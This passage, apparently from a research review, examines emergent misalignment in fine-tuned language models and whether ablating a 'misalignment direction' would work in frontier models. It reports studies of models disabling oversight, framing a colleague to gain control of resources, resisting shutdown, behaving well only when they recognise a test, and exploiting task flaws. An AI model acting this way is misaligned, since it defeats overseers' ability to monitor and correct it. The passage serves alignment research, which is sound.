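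Model family probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Drake and Eberstadt cite work by Edward Turner and colleagues in which misalignment increased with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but not in Gemma. When Drake and Eberstadt trained Gemma-2-27B on insecure code, it wrote insecure code 21% of the time, compared with 10% for the control model. But it gave misaligned answers only 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the control, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

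These studies measured how readily a model becomes misaligned, but not how many directions carry the misalignment, which is what matters for ablation. A larger model could become misaligned more easily through either one strong direction or many weak ones.

### How the fine-tuning method changes the result

Drake and Eberstadt trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which trains all of a model's weights. The model gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time after LoRA and 0.3% after full fine-tuning. The difference held across four training runs. Changing the learning rate and the number of passes through the data never raised the fully fine-tuned model's misalignment rate above 1.6% of coherent prose answers.

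They also measured the cosine similarity between the misalignment direction and the average change in activations from fine-tuning. The next table shows this similarity alongside the misalignment rate.

| Method | Misaligned answers | Cosine with the misalignment direction |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | −0.10 |

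Drake and Eberstadt think LoRA uses the misalignment direction as a shortcut because, unlike full fine-tuning, it has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill. Full fine-tuning of this model on this data would produce almost no misalignment to ablate.

Full fine-tuning has produced misalignment in other cases. Bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers under full fine-tuning in the same model, and OpenAI's researchers made GPT-4o misaligned by fully fine-tuning it on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o's representations than in Qwen's, but they could not measure this in GPT-4o.

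The medical result may also mean that full fine-tuning spreads the cause more widely. Drake and Eberstadt decomposed the weight change into components and tested the model with only the largest ones kept. Misalignment rose steadily as they kept more, so no single component was responsible. However, many weight components can write along the same activation direction, so this doesn't establish that misalignment also needs many activation directions.

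### How stable the organisms are

Training the same model with the same method doesn't reliably produce the same misaligned model. One of Drake and Eberstadt's LoRA runs on insecure code gave only one misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, too few to extract a direction. Schreiber and Goldstein found a significant effect in one run of Llama-3.1-70B but not in the other. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the effect was absent after 8 of 40 training steps, though the model had already learned at least 93% of the coding task. The result of an ablation study may therefore depend on which run and checkpoint it uses.

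The control experiment that first linked emergent misalignment to apparent intent is also hard to reproduce in small models. When Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the same code with an educational explanation. The explanation should have reduced misalignment but, if anything, increased it.

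Rao and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-14B can change back and forth by training it on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the second round of risky advice failed to make the model misaligned again. They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round did make the model misaligned.

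Rao and colleagues state in their abstract that the rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length, but in the body they describe realignment soon after the correction. Nadaf concludes that realignment still occurred but did not last. The discrepancy is hard to resolve because Rao and colleagues show misalignment rates only in charts. Nadaf also points out that they report no repeated training runs or significance tests.

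When aligned answers are long and misaligned ones are short, the difference-of-means direction used for ablation may partly represent length. Experimenters can reduce this risk by matching answer lengths before extracting the direction.

Rao and colleagues also found no reliable internal sign of the change. Earlier work had reported that the LoRA weights change direction abruptly during training at about the time misalignament appears. Rao and colleagues saw this in the first round of training but not in later ones, even though the model's behaviour changed again. An internal marker found in one training run may not appear in the next, even when the base model is the same.

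### Evidence that the results may transfer

OpenAI's steering of GPT-4o is the only measurement in the table from inside a model that was at the frontier when it was released. It is good evidence that directions related to misalignment exist in large commercial models, but without an ablation, we can't tell from this result how much of the misalignment depends on them.

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation*, fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from 0% to 40.7%, and steering with an honesty vector from the model before fine-tuning lowered it. The paper infers that fine-tuning had not rotated the honesty direction, but the old vector could also have worked after a partial rotation. If the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.8, 80% of a push along the old one would still act along the new one.

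Fine-tuning had lowered the model's score on an honesty benchmark from 56.3% to 46.2%, and steering with the honesty vector raised it above its original level. The vector may therefore have outweighed the cause of the misalignment without removing it.

Smaller models from different families also share some regularities. Li and colleagues studied six models with 14 to 32 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Olmo families. They used the unmodified model's activations to measure how close each of 822 prompts was to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and the badness of the answer was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

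The −0.73 figure is somewhat optimistic because Li and colleagues chose the best layer for each combination, though the relationship also held at many other layers. This relationship gives some reason to expect larger models to generalise from bad data in a similar way. But it also suggests that misbehaviour depends on how closely a question resembles the training data, which a single switch for misalignment would not explain.

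Tagade and colleagues found another effect shared across models, this time including GPT-4.1. They showed each model two summaries and asked which it had written. After harmful fine-tuning, accuracy fell to about chance in all but one combination of model and dataset. Many of the fine-tuned models also gave dozens of different answers to "Who are you?". These are similarities in behaviour, and the idea that the same internal direction causes them is a conjecture.

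Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment during fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.60. They speculate that alignment in those models may be more concentrated along one direction, so disrupting that direction does more harm. But they did not examine activations, and a model that starts with a higher score can lose more points whatever the mechanism.

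### Reasons the results may not transfer

Frontier models differ in how they respond to instructions. Jalal-Kamali pressed six models to reveal the reasoning behind their answers. GPT-5 gave the answer but withheld its reasoning on 99 of 100 requests, while the other five models never did this in 500 requests. When told to keep concerns about values out of their reasoning, Claude Opus 4.7 objected or refused on 25 of 100 requests and GPT-5 on 21. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so once, and the other three models never did. Jalal-Kamali measured these differences in behavior, but it is a conjecture that they reflect different internal mechanisms.

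The same training can also affect two misaligned models differently. Tagade and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes, which raised its average score on four misalignment measures from 0.03 to 0.49. Further training, either to recognise its own summaries or on any of three sets of ordinary factual data, brought the average back to between 0.05 and 0.08. In Qwen2.5-32B, self-recognition training was the least effective of the four.

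Another important difference is that developers use reinforcement learning heavily on frontier models, which rewards results instead of supplying text to imitate. Wang and colleagues showed that it can cause emergent misalignment. But Schreiber and Goldstein cite a study by Taylor and colleagues in which training Qwen3-32B and a smaller Qwen3 model to exploit flaws in their tasks produced little or no broad misalignment. None of the organisms in the projection experiments was created through reinforcement learning, so it is unknown how ablation would work on such a model.

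Misalignment could persist after ablation in models that reason at length. Suppose a model writes early in its reasoning that it will disable a monitor, and an experimenter then removes the misalignment direction. The plan remains in the model's input, so the model may still follow it as it would any other written plan. Removing the direction from the first token onward might prevent the model from writing the plan.

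No one has tested in model organisms of misalignment whether plans written during reasoning preserve the misaligned behaviour after ablation. Researchers have measured misalignment in reasoning models, and Schreiber and Goldstein cite a rate of about 42% for Qwen3-32B after training on bad medical advice. But testing this would require starting the ablation at different points in the reasoning.

Agentic use, in which a model acts over many steps, can also distinguish between kinds of misconduct that a set of questions would combine. Tagade and colleagues tested whether GPT-4.1 would disable oversight or frame a colleague to gain more control over company resources. Fine-tuning on unpopular tastes worsened both behaviours. When they first trained the model on correct advice, the later fine-tuning did less damage on the oversight test but more on a test of truthfulness. Training first on general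 knowledge had the opposite effect. The model was given descriptions of situations but no tools, so its behaviour in real agentic use could differ.

A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. None of the projection experiments appears to have checked for this. If ablation made a model more likely to recognise the test, the misalignment rate could fall for that reason alone. GPT-4.1 has shown a related dependence on context. After training on insecure code, it identified itself normally, but when researchers told it to answer as a Python string, it gave unstable answers about its identity.

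Larger networks may also be better able to replace an ablated direction with other components, because they have more layers and wider activations. The self-repair studies did not measure how compensation for a misalignment direction changes with model size. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* provides some evidence of multiple dimensions at 27 billion parameters. Misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B rose as the researchers kept more dimensions of the steering vectors, though they still describe the effect as concentrated in a few dimensions.

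### What developers can test and outsiders cannot

Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o, but the other developer interventions in these studies worked through prompts or training. Google DeepMind, for example, changed the instructions when it investigated shutdown resistance in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tagade and colleagues report that developers have also used inoculation prompting in frontier systems. They tell the model during training that the bad behaviour is requested or belongs to a malicious character, so that it is less likely to adopt the behaviour as its own. Inoculation prompting can reduce misalignment without showing which directions mediate it.

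Without the weights, outsiders can't extract a direction from a model, remove it or measure activations along it. They may be able to fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service and observe its behaviour, as Tagade's group did with GPT-4.1. But the developer need not disclose whether the service trains all the weights or uses a low-rank method. In Qwen2.5-32B, that choice largely determined whether fine-tuning on insecure code caused broad misalignment.

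What researchers can learn about a frontier model also depends on what its developer makes available. Schreiber and Goldstein couldn't get intermediate checkpoints of GPT-4o, so they couldn't tell when its misalignment appeared. Even published weights may not match the version that a company runs. Jalal-Kamali could examine the internals of only one of his six models because it was the only open-weight model whose published weights matched the version he had tested.

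### A direct test on a large open-weight model

Qwen3-235B is a good candidate for testing transfer because it became misaligned in both of Schreiber and Goldstein's training runs and the Qwen3 family includes much smaller models. Researchers could fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 30 and 235 billion parameters on the same bad medical advice. Insecure code would be less useful for comparing sizes, since the smaller models might show too little misalignment to ablate. Each size would need several training runs and a matching version trained on good advice.

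The researchers would extract a separate direction from each organism and project it out twice, once at a single layer and once at every layer. They would need to search for the best single layer in each model. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, adding vectors at layers 24 and 25 of Qwen3.5-27B caused almost no misalignment, although layer 24 was an effective place to ablate in Qwen2.5-14B. The researchers would mainly report how F, the fraction of added misalignment removed, changes with model size.

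This comparison needs a fairly large number of sampled answers. Suppose two model organisms each give misaligned answers 20% of the time and their unmodified versions never do. If ablation removes 90% of the misalignment from one and 75% from the other, the rates fall to 2% and 5%. An experimenter would need about 600 independent answers from each ablated model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

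Qwen3-235B is also a mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only some of its feed-forward parts. Removing a direction could change this routing, which might alter behaviour for reasons unrelated to misalignment. The experimenters should therefore include control ablations that change the routing by a similar amount.

At 16 bits per parameter, the weights take up about 470 gigabytes. They would fit on Drake and Eberstadt's largest machine, which had eight processors with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes in total. DeepSeek-V3.1 would be too large for that machine even at 8 bits per parameter.

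The same researchers could test baseline compliance by also removing the direction from the unmodified Qwen3-235B. A frontier developer could repeat both experiments on its own model and publish the rates without releasing the weights.
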